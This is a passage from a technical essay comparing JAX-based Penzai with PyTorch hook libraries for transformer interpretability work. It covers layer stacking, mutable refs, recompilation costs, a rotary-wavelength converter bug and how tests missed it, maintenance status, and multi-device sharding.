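In a transformer, `carry` is the residual stream and `blocks` contains the weights of each block. If the body returns its attention weights as `out`, the result is one array with an extra axis for the blocks. This is a convenient way to get every block's attention weights, but it wastes memory if you want only one block's. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the attention weights of Gemma 7B's 448 heads take about 1.8 GB in float32, compared with 64 MB for a single block.

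This isn't possible in a `while` loop, because everything the loop carries must keep the same shape and JAX doesn't know in advance how many times it will run. In the Flax forum question *sowing across nnx.while_loop*, johnnewsom reported that `sow` failed inside one. The reply recommends creating a counter and an array of the maximum size before the loop, then writing each new value at the next index. Text generation that runs until the model produces an end-of-text token is a loop of this kind, so a researcher who wants an activation for every generated token has to choose a maximum length first.

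Mutable state also doesn't work if the loop only refers to it instead of taking it as an input. *In combination with jax.lax.scan* gives the example of a dropout layer that needs to update its random-number state inside a scan. The solution is to pass the whole model through the loop as `carry`. `pz.variable_jit` likewise requires mutable state to be passed in as an argument.

### One block that stands for twenty-eight

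The main reason to use `scan` for a transformer is to shorten compile time. A Python loop over 28 blocks puts 28 copies of the block's operations into the jaxpr, and XLA has to process every one. `scan` records the block once and repeats it, so the program stays about the same length however deep the model is. Haliax's *ArrayStacked* notes that unrolled loops can also increase accelerator memory use. Flax's *Introduce a mode for a faster nn.scan mode* describes a change that lets users skip a second trace of the loop body, and reports considerable time savings for larger models.

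Penzai's version, `LayerStack`, stores a single prototype layer whose arrays have an additional named axis wherever the blocks differ (Penzai, *LayerStack*). A researcher who searches a stacked Gemma for `Attention` therefore finds one layer instead of 28, and `.pick_nth_selected(5)` has no matching layer to select.

The common task is still possible, because its intervention depends on numbers that can vary from block to block. If the stack's axis has the name `blocks`, the mask becomes:

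```python
keep = pz.nx.wrap(
    jnp.ones((28, 16)).at[5, 3].set(0.0)
).tag("blocks", "heads")
```

`LayerStack` should pass each block its own row of 16 numbers, with a zero only for head 3 in the sixth block. `AttendToFirst` now runs 28 times, but it takes little compute. This form also has an advantage, since one array controls every head in the model.

Changing the structure of a single block is harder. To linearize only the sixth feed-forward layer, a researcher would have to put both versions in the prototype and choose between them with a JAX conditional, or go back to separate blocks. Recording is also more complicated, because each `StateVariable` inside a stack needs metadata to indicate whether the blocks share it or each have their own. The `Record` layer from the common task would not meet this requirement as written. For exploratory work on a moderately sized model, separate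 blocks are probably worth the longer compilation.

### JAX's own mutable arrays

JAX now has a mutable array type, which might make some of this machinery unnecessary. JAX's *Ref* describes an array that a function can read and write in place, even under `jit`:

```python
saved = jax.new_ref(0.0)

@jax.jit
def f(x):
    h = x * x
    saved[...] = h
    return h + 1
```

After `f(3.0)`, `saved` contains 9, and after `f(4.0)` it contains 16. If `saved` were a Python list instead of a ref, the function would have stored a single placeholder. The value doesn't have to pass through the functions in between, so you can put a recorder deep inside a model without changing the code above it. A ref also works inside `scan`, where the body can write each block's activation into its own row.

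Refs also suit caches, because JAX updates them in place automatically. A compiled function that takes an ordinary array and returns an updated one normally needs memory for both, unless the caller donates the input, which lets JAX reuse its memory.

But several restrictions affect recording:

- **Shape.** A ref has a fixed size, so the researcher has to know the prompt's length before creating one for attention weights. A ref can't grow like a list.
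- **Gradients.** If JAX is differentiating the function, the recorder has to store `jax.lax.stop_gradient(h)`. Storing `h` itself raises an error.
- **Batches.** A function under `vmap` can't write to a ref that it refers to from outside, because the examples would compete for one location. The researcher has to create a ref with a batch axis and pass it in as an argument.
- **Sharing.** JAX doesn't accept the same ref twice among the arguments of a compiled function. A model that contains one ref in two places, as Penzai allows for its variables, would still need something to remove the duplicate.

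The rule about batches matters most for Equinox users, who usually run batches with `vmap`. Passing the ref down to the recorder as an argument brings back much of the passing of values between functions that refs were meant to remove.

Refs also conflict with `jax.remat`, which runs part of the function a second time. JAX's *[mutable-arrays] make one-level remat work with refs* calls it ambiguous whether a write should then happen once or twice, and proposes that only the first run should count. According to JAX's guide, `remat` still can't be used on functions that write to outside refs.

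The feature is also quite new. JAX's *Change log* for version 0.11.2, released in September 2026, includes a fix for a crash when users applied `vmap` to certain scans containing refs. For now, calls to compiled functions that take refs start more slowly than other calls, which matters mainly for very small models. Haliax already has a version of the feature with named axes. According to Penzai's documentation, its variables could work directly with JAX's transformations once JAX has the necessary features, but the documentation still describes extracting the variables before each transformation.

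So refs simplify a compiled run on one prompt of known length, which is the easiest case. For batches and gradients, returning the activation as an ordinary output is still less likely to go wrong.

### Which edits need a new compilation

Recompilation is the least obvious drawback of an editable model. Inserting a layer changes the model's structure, so the next call has to trace and compile everything again, which isn't necessary after changing only the numbers in an array. The table applies when the researcher passes the model to the compiled function as an argument.

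| Change since the last call | New trace? |
|---|---|
| Different tokens, same prompt length | No |
| Longer prompt | Yes |
| A different head set to zero in `keep` | No |
| A layer inserted, removed or swapped | Yes |
| One more array in a Penzai log | Yes |
| Same array, but a different type of device placement | Yes |

The last row comes from a change in JAX 0.5.1. JAX now traces a function separately for an array on a single device and for the same array placed through a one-device mesh, although the numbers and the hardware are identical.

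Suppose a model takes 30 seconds to compile and a researcher wants to test all 448 heads of Gemma 7B separately. Inserting a new layer for each head would require 448 compilations, which would take almost four hours, not counting the runs themselves. Inserting a masking layer in every block at the start and then changing only the masks would require one compilation. A new Penzai user could easily write the first version by accident, because it follows more naturally from the idea of editing a model freely.

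Compilation is optional. JAX runs uncompiled code one operation at a time, which is often the better choice for a single experiment. If compiling takes $C$ seconds and saves $s$ seconds per run, it saves time overall only after $C/s$ runs with the same structure. For a 30-second compilation that saves half a second per run, that is 60 runs. A researcher who prints the model, edits it and looks at one result before editing it again may never run the same structure that many times.

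Passing the model as an argument also matters for correctness. If the compiled function instead reads `patched_model` as a global variable, it keeps using the first version, and the sweep returns the first head's result 448 times.

### Hooks under `torch.compile`

A PyTorch user in eager mode has none of these problems. Attaching a hook affects only what Python does on the next call, so a sweep can attach a different hook for every head without compiling anything. However, every run then misses the speedup that compilation can provide.

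`torch.compile` traces the hooks that are on the model at the first call and compiles them together with the layers. On later calls, PyTorch runs quick checks, known as guards, to confirm that the conditions the compiled code depends on still hold, and it recompiles if one fails. By default, these guards have long left out a module's hooks, because checking them would slow down every call. Attaching or removing a hook later may therefore have no effect on the compiled model, and PyTorch gives no warning. Setting `torch._dynamo.config.skip_nnmodule_hook_guards` to false adds the checks.

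This also makes the clean-up from a `with` block less reliable. Python removes the hook from the module when the block ends, but the compiled code may still contain it. A researcher can get a clean baseline by running the uncompiled model or by resetting the compiler first.

Recording activations works better under PyTorch's compiler than under `jax.jit`. PyTorch's compiler tracks common changes to Python objects, such as adding an item to a list, and applies them with real tensors after the compiled code has run, so a simple recording hook can still fill its list on every call.

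PyTorch's `vmap` behaves more like JAX's. In an example from PyTorch's *func.ux_limitations.rst*, a function prints a message and removes an item from a list, and `vmap` applies it to a batch of three. The message appears once and the list loses one item, because PyTorch runs the function once on a wrapped tensor that represents the whole batch. A recording hook would likewise store one wrapped tensor instead of three ordinary ones.

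PyTorch models can also use stacked layers when they run through PyTorch/XLA, which uses the same compiler as JAX. PyTorch's *Optimizing Repeated Layers with scan and scan_layers* describes replacing the loop over blocks with a function that traces the first layer and reuses the result for the rest. The function requires every layer to have the same logic, so it doesn't work with a hook on just one block.

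For a long sweep on a compiled PyTorch model, the safest method, as in JAX, is to attach one masking hook per block before the first call, leave the hooks in place, and change only the values in a mask tensor between runs.

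## Fidelity, model coverage, speed and upkeep

An experiment on Gemma or Llama is only informative if the model on the researcher's machine computes the same function as the released model. Wrapping mostly ensures this without extra work because it runs the published code. A Penzai model is a reimplementation, so a converter has to copy the original weights and settings into it correctly. For more than five months in 2024, the converter for Llama and Mistral models apparently set one number incorrectly.

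### The rotary wavelength

To rotate a query or key, rotary position embeddings split its $d$ entries into $d/2$ pairs and turn pair $j$ at position $p$ through the angle

$$\theta_j(p) = p \, b^{-2j/d}.$$

The constant $b$ is called the wavelength in Penzai and `rope_theta` in Hugging Face. Pair 0 turns by one radian per token whatever $b$ is, and later pairs turn more slowly. The positions of two tokens affect their attention score only through the distance between them. If a query and a key point in the same direction in some pair before the rotation, that pair contributes to the score in proportion to the cosine of the angle it turns over that distance.

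Model developers choose different values of $b$. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists a default of 10,000 for Llama models. *Llama 3 8B 64K*, by winglian, describes a long-context version of Llama 3 8B that uses 500,000. *Source code for mistral_v0_2.model.rotary_embedding*, from mistral-v02-jax, shows that an independent JAX version of Mistral v0.2 uses 1,000,000.

The early converter seems to have used Penzai's default `rope_theta` of 10,000 for every model. Llama models that use this value were not affected. Version 0.2.4, released on December 16, 2024, corrected the conversion, and Penzai's code now copies `rope_theta` from the original model.

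In Mistral v0.2, each head's queries and keys have 128 entries. For pair 32 and two tokens 1,000 positions apart, the angles are

$$1000 \times 1{,}000{,}000^{-1/2} = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1000 \times 10{,}000^{-1/2} = 10.$$

The cosine of 1 radian is 0.54, and the cosine of 10 radians is −0.84. A pair that should have raised the attention score lowers it instead. The effect on other pairs varies a lot:

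| Pair | Distance in tokens | Correct angle and cosine | Wrong angle and cosine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 10, −0.84 | 10, −0.84 |
| 16 | 10 | 0.32, 0.95 | 1.00, 0.54 |
| 32 | 1,000 | 1.00, 0.54 | 10, −0.84 |
| 63 | 1,000 | 0.001, 1.00 | 0.12, 0.99 |

The fastest and slowest pairs hardly change, so a model with this error may still have written passable text on short prompts. That could be why the error wasn't fixed until December, although Penzai had supported Llama and Mistral since June. Interpretability research is especially vulnerable to this kind of mistake because many of its hypotheses are about which position a head attends to. A researcher who mapped the induction heads of an affected model would have been describing a different network from the one that was released.

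### Why the tests missed it, and how to catch the next one

Penzai already had tests that compared its models with Hugging Face's. They built tiny random models, with three layers and a vocabulary of 11 tokens, and converted them. But the Llama and Mistral tests seem to have used the default `rope_theta` of 10,000, which is also Penzai's default, so a converter that ignored the setting would have passed.

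A later change to the tests listed all the settings explicitly but kept the value of 10,000. The reviewer wondered whether these settings were representative of the models people use, and suggested using those of Llama 3.1 8B with fewer layers. This is good advice for anyone testing a converter, because a test can only detect that the code ignores a setting if the test uses a value other than the default.

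Version 0.2.4 also extended a configuration check to every Hugging Face conversion. The check compares a model's settings with the defaults for its family and treats any difference as a possible incompatibility. It skips a handwritten list of settings that the converter either handles or can safely ignore (such as the ID of the token that begins a text). This should catch an option that Penzai's developers never considered, but not a listed one that the converter handles wrongly.

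The activation function nearly caused an error of that second type. In Hugging Face's library, `gelu` means the exact GELU function, while JAX's function of the same name uses an approximation by default. For an input of 1, they return 0.8413 and 0.8412. A contributor's change passed the name through unchanged, and the reviewer noticed. Penzai's *LlamalikeTransformerConfig* now lists the exact and approximate versions as separate options. The difference is too small to matter for most experiments, but it would make it harder to tell whether a remaining discrepancy comes from rounding.

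The checks are in the converters for specific families. Penzai also has a general one, and Penzai's *llamalike_from_huggingface_model* has a warning that it "blindly assumes" Llama's defaults. Even with the specific converters, it is worth comparing the two models directly before running any interventions:

```python
ids = tokenizer(long_text, return_tensors="pt").input_ids
with torch.no_grad():
    expected = hf_model(ids).logits.numpy()

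tokens = pz.nx.wrap(jnp.asarray(ids.numpy()), "batch", "seq")
actual = pz_model(tokens).unwrap("batch", "seq", "vocabulary")

error = np.abs(np.asarray(actual) - expected).max(axis=(0, 2))
```

Both models should run in float32, since rounding in lower-precision formats can hide a small mistake. `error` contains the largest disagreement at each position, and the first position where it rises above rounding level can help identify the mistake. For example, a wrong rotary wavelength has no effect at the first token, which can attend only to itself, but shows up from the second token on, so a test with a one-token prompt would miss it.

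Some Mistral models use a sliding-window mask, which lets each token attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, 4,096 by default. If this mask is missing or wrong in the converted model, its outputs still match the original's until the prompt is longer than the window. According to Penzai's *mistral_from_huggingface_model*, users have to adjust the mask themselves for longer inputs, although Penzai also has a layer that applies a sliding-window mask.

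When the outputs differ, comparing the residual stream after each block narrows down the source of the difference. Gradients are worth comparing too if the experiment will use them. MaxText is a JAX library of large language models whose tests compare both outputs and gradients with those of Hugging Face's versions, for each type of block and for slices of real models.

Comparing weights is less reliable, because a correct conversion can change them. Penzai's *gemma_from_pretrained_checkpoint* describes how the Gemma converter splits the combined query, key and value weights into three matrices. The converter also adds one to every normalization weight, because Google's code does this during the forward pass. Normalization weights in the two libraries therefore differ by one even when the conversion is correct.

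### Models that Penzai can load

Penzai loads Gemma 1 and 2, Llama, Mistral, and GPT-NeoX, the architecture of Pythia, a series of models of different sizes that many researchers use to study training. Penzai's guide describes how to load Gemma from Google's Flax weights. For the other families, it describes loading the PyTorch model from Hugging Face and then converting it, which may require enough memory for two copies of the weights.

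Support for a model family doesn't guarantee that every model in it will work. According to the documentation for Penzai's *llama_from_huggingface_model*, other models with the same architecture and configuration may be supported but are untested. Llama 3.1 is a likely problem, despite the reviewer's suggestion to borrow its settings. It rescales its slower rotary frequencies to handle long texts, and Penzai's configuration has no setting for that rescaling rule. The configuration check should flag this, and someone would then have to add the rescaling before using the model.

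Adding Gemma 3 to Penzai shows roughly how much work a new architecture takes when it resembles an old one. The change added about 150 lines to the Gemma file, as well as options in the shared code. In Gemma 3, five of every six blocks attend only to the most recent tokens, 512 in the smallest model and 1,024 in the others, and the sixth attends to the whole text. The two types of block use different rotary wavelengths, 10,000 and 1,000,000, so the converter could now repeat its earlier mistake with either value.

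The change also fixed how Penzai recognizes a Gemma model. The old code counted the blocks, which couldn't distinguish Gemma 2 2B from Gemma 3 1B because both have 26. The new code also checks for the extra normalization that Gemma 3 applies to queries and keys.

This seems a modest amount of work for four new models, and it supports Johnson's claim that small, reusable layers make variants easier to build. But no release includes the new models, so a researcher who wants Gemma 3 has to install Penzai from the repository.

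Other recent models would be harder to add. MaxText's release notes describe Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which repeats a cycle of three linear-attention blocks and one sparse-attention block, and whose feed-forward layers route tokens among 512 expert networks. Linear attention keeps a running summary of the text instead of computing a softmax over earlier tokens. Penzai's `Attention` class would need a redesign to fit the linear-attention blocks, which have no attention weights for the common task to change. PyTorch wrappers can't create those weights either, but they can run such a model and read its modules' outputs.

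### Who maintains the libraries

Version 0.2.5 of Penzai (2025) came out on April 8, 2025, and Penzai's package page still listed it as the current release in late November 2026. According to Beam's *Is google-deepmind/penzai still actively maintained?* (2026), the last commit to the repository was on June 22, 2025, and Beam's *google-deepmind/penzai* showed no newer one in October 2026. Beam, a website that scores open-source projects automatically, classifies Penzai as "dying". Beam says it applies that label aggressively, but nearly a year and a half without a commit is enough to suggest that Penzai is no longer actively maintained.

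An inactive library can stop working when its dependencies change, and Penzai depends on JAX, which changes often. Earlier Penzai releases adapted to these changes. According to the release notes, version 0.2.2 removed references to a field that JAX had deprecated, and version 0.2.3 rewrote a class to prepare for planned changes in JAX. The only change listed for version 0.2.5 is a fix for a test that broke with a new version of Treescope.

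Penzai requires JAX 0.4.23 or later and sets no upper limit, so a fresh installation can combine Penzai code from April 2025 with a version of JAX from late 2026. This may work, but nobody has committed to fixing it if it doesn't. Someone starting a long project in Penzai should record the exact versions of both libraries and rerun the comparison with the original model after any upgrade.

Mishax isn't very active either. Google DeepMind's repository had 19 commits by 2025, 15 of them from Kramár, and no packaged releases. This is less of a problem because Mishax is tiny and contains no transformer of its own. A researcher who doesn't need updates to the model code can also pin its version and keep the patches unchanged.

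Flax is in a much stronger position, with a dedicated team at Google DeepMind (Heek, Levskaya and colleagues, *Flax*, 2024). NNsight had a new release as recently as November 2026, and it also benefits from outside work because Hugging Face and the model developers write the code it wraps. For a research group choosing a tool in late 2026, upkeep is probably the strongest practical argument against Penzai. The group would have to maintain the library as well as do the research, and the design's advantages don't reduce that work by much.

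Ten people have contributed to Penzai's repository, and about 1,900 GitHub users have starred it. Neither number measures how many studies depend on Penzai, and stars are an especially poor guide because people star projects they never install.

### What a large study needs

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) studied how Gemma 1 2B infers a task from examples, such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". The study is a good example of a workload an interpretability library has to handle. Penzai can load Gemma 1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as the model on which other researchers first developed the sparse feature circuits method.

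The study starts from task vectors. Averaging the residual stream at the arrows over many prompts gives a vector that, when added to a prompt with no examples, makes the model perform the task anyway. To find out what such a vector contains, Kharlapenko and colleagues approximate it as a weighted sum of sparse-autoencoder features. They choose the weights $\theta$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1,$$

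where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ measures how poorly the model does the task after they add the reconstructed vector. The second term pushes unneeded weights toward zero. Across several models, this removed 50–80% of the active features while keeping the vector's effect. Among the remaining features, they identified some that carry out the task. About 90% of these features' activation in the prompts was on the arrows.

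They then looked for the features that activate these. Testing thousands of features one by one would take a forward pass for each, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of changing an activation $a$ to $a'$ from a gradient:

$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

Here $m$ is a measure of the model's output. One backward pass gives the gradient of $m$ with respect to every activation. The search found features that detect the task earlier in the prompt, and disabling them also disabled the features that carry out the task.

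Kharlapenko and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and the attention outputs. For the feed-forward layers they trained transcoders, which take a layer's input and predict its output. Their work involves adding a vector to the residual stream and taking gradients through these networks. Penzai users can do this by inserting or replacing layers, but PyTorch users can reach the same points in the model with hooks at module boundaries. The choice of library would therefore have to rest on speed or on what the researchers already know.

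### Speed

Nobody appears to have published a controlled speed comparison between Penzai and a hook library. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed NNsight only against other PyTorch libraries. The roughly 47-fold speedup for the tiny Equinox models in the induction-head study is for compiled over uncompiled JAX, so it doesn't show how either compares with PyTorch.

The workload probably matters more than the library. When Kharlapenko and colleagues optimize $\theta$, every step runs the same computation on inputs of the same size, and only the values change. Compilation suits this in either framework, whereas uncompiled code is better for exploratory editing.

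Penzai's structure shouldn't slow down a compiled run by much, because the compiled code doesn't include the layer objects. In an uncompiled run, Python goes through every layer, axis name and side input each time. This overhead would matter most for small models and short prompts, where the arithmetic takes little time.

A fair benchmark would run the same weights on the same GPU, in the same number format, and make the same intervention in each library. Both libraries would have to use explicit attention, because a fused kernel in only one could easily outweigh any difference between the libraries themselves. The benchmark would also report the first run separately from later ones, because a single average could favor either library, depending on how many runs it covered.

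### Models that need several devices

A 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 54 GB at two bytes per weight, more than many accelerators can hold. JAX can split each array across several devices. Flax's *Scale up on multiple devices* explains that researchers write the code as if for one device, and `jax.jit` compiles it to run on all of them. They usually still have to specify how to divide the weights, because a poor division makes the devices spend much of their time exchanging data.

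This suits interventions well. Suppose eight devices divide the 16 heads of a Gemma 7B attention layer, two heads each. Inside the compiled function, the attention weights still look like one array with 16 heads, so the `AttendToFirst` layer from the common task can redirect head 3 without specifying which device holds it. The compiler adds any communication that the edit requires.

Penzai's guide shows how to split the last axis of every weight array across devices while loading Gemma. The functions in Penzai's *sharding_util* can instead split arrays by axis name, for example along `heads` wherever an array has that axis. The same module includes a layer that sets how devices divide an activation, and a researcher can insert it like any other layer. Penzai's eight-device tutorial runs on an ordinary CPU, which JAX can treat as eight devices. Researchers can therefore find mistakes in how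 they split arrays before paying for accelerators.

None of this is unique to Penzai. Gemma's *Sharding* runs the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with Google's original JAX code on eight TPU devices, each holding just under 7 GB of weights if they are divided evenly. Mishax patches that codebase, so its users should get the same benefit without converting the model, and with a newer version of Gemma than any Penzai release supports.

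PyTorch users often take the simpler approach of putting different blocks on different GPUs. Each activation is then complete on one GPU, and hooks work as usual if the replacement values are on the same GPU, but the GPUs mostly work one at a time on a single batch. Splitting each layer across GPUs keeps them all busy, but a plain hook inside a split layer may receive only the heads on its own GPU. Code meant to change "head 3" could then change a different head on each GPU. NNsight users can avoid setting up the hardware themselves by sending the experiment to NDIF, if NDIF hosts the model they need.
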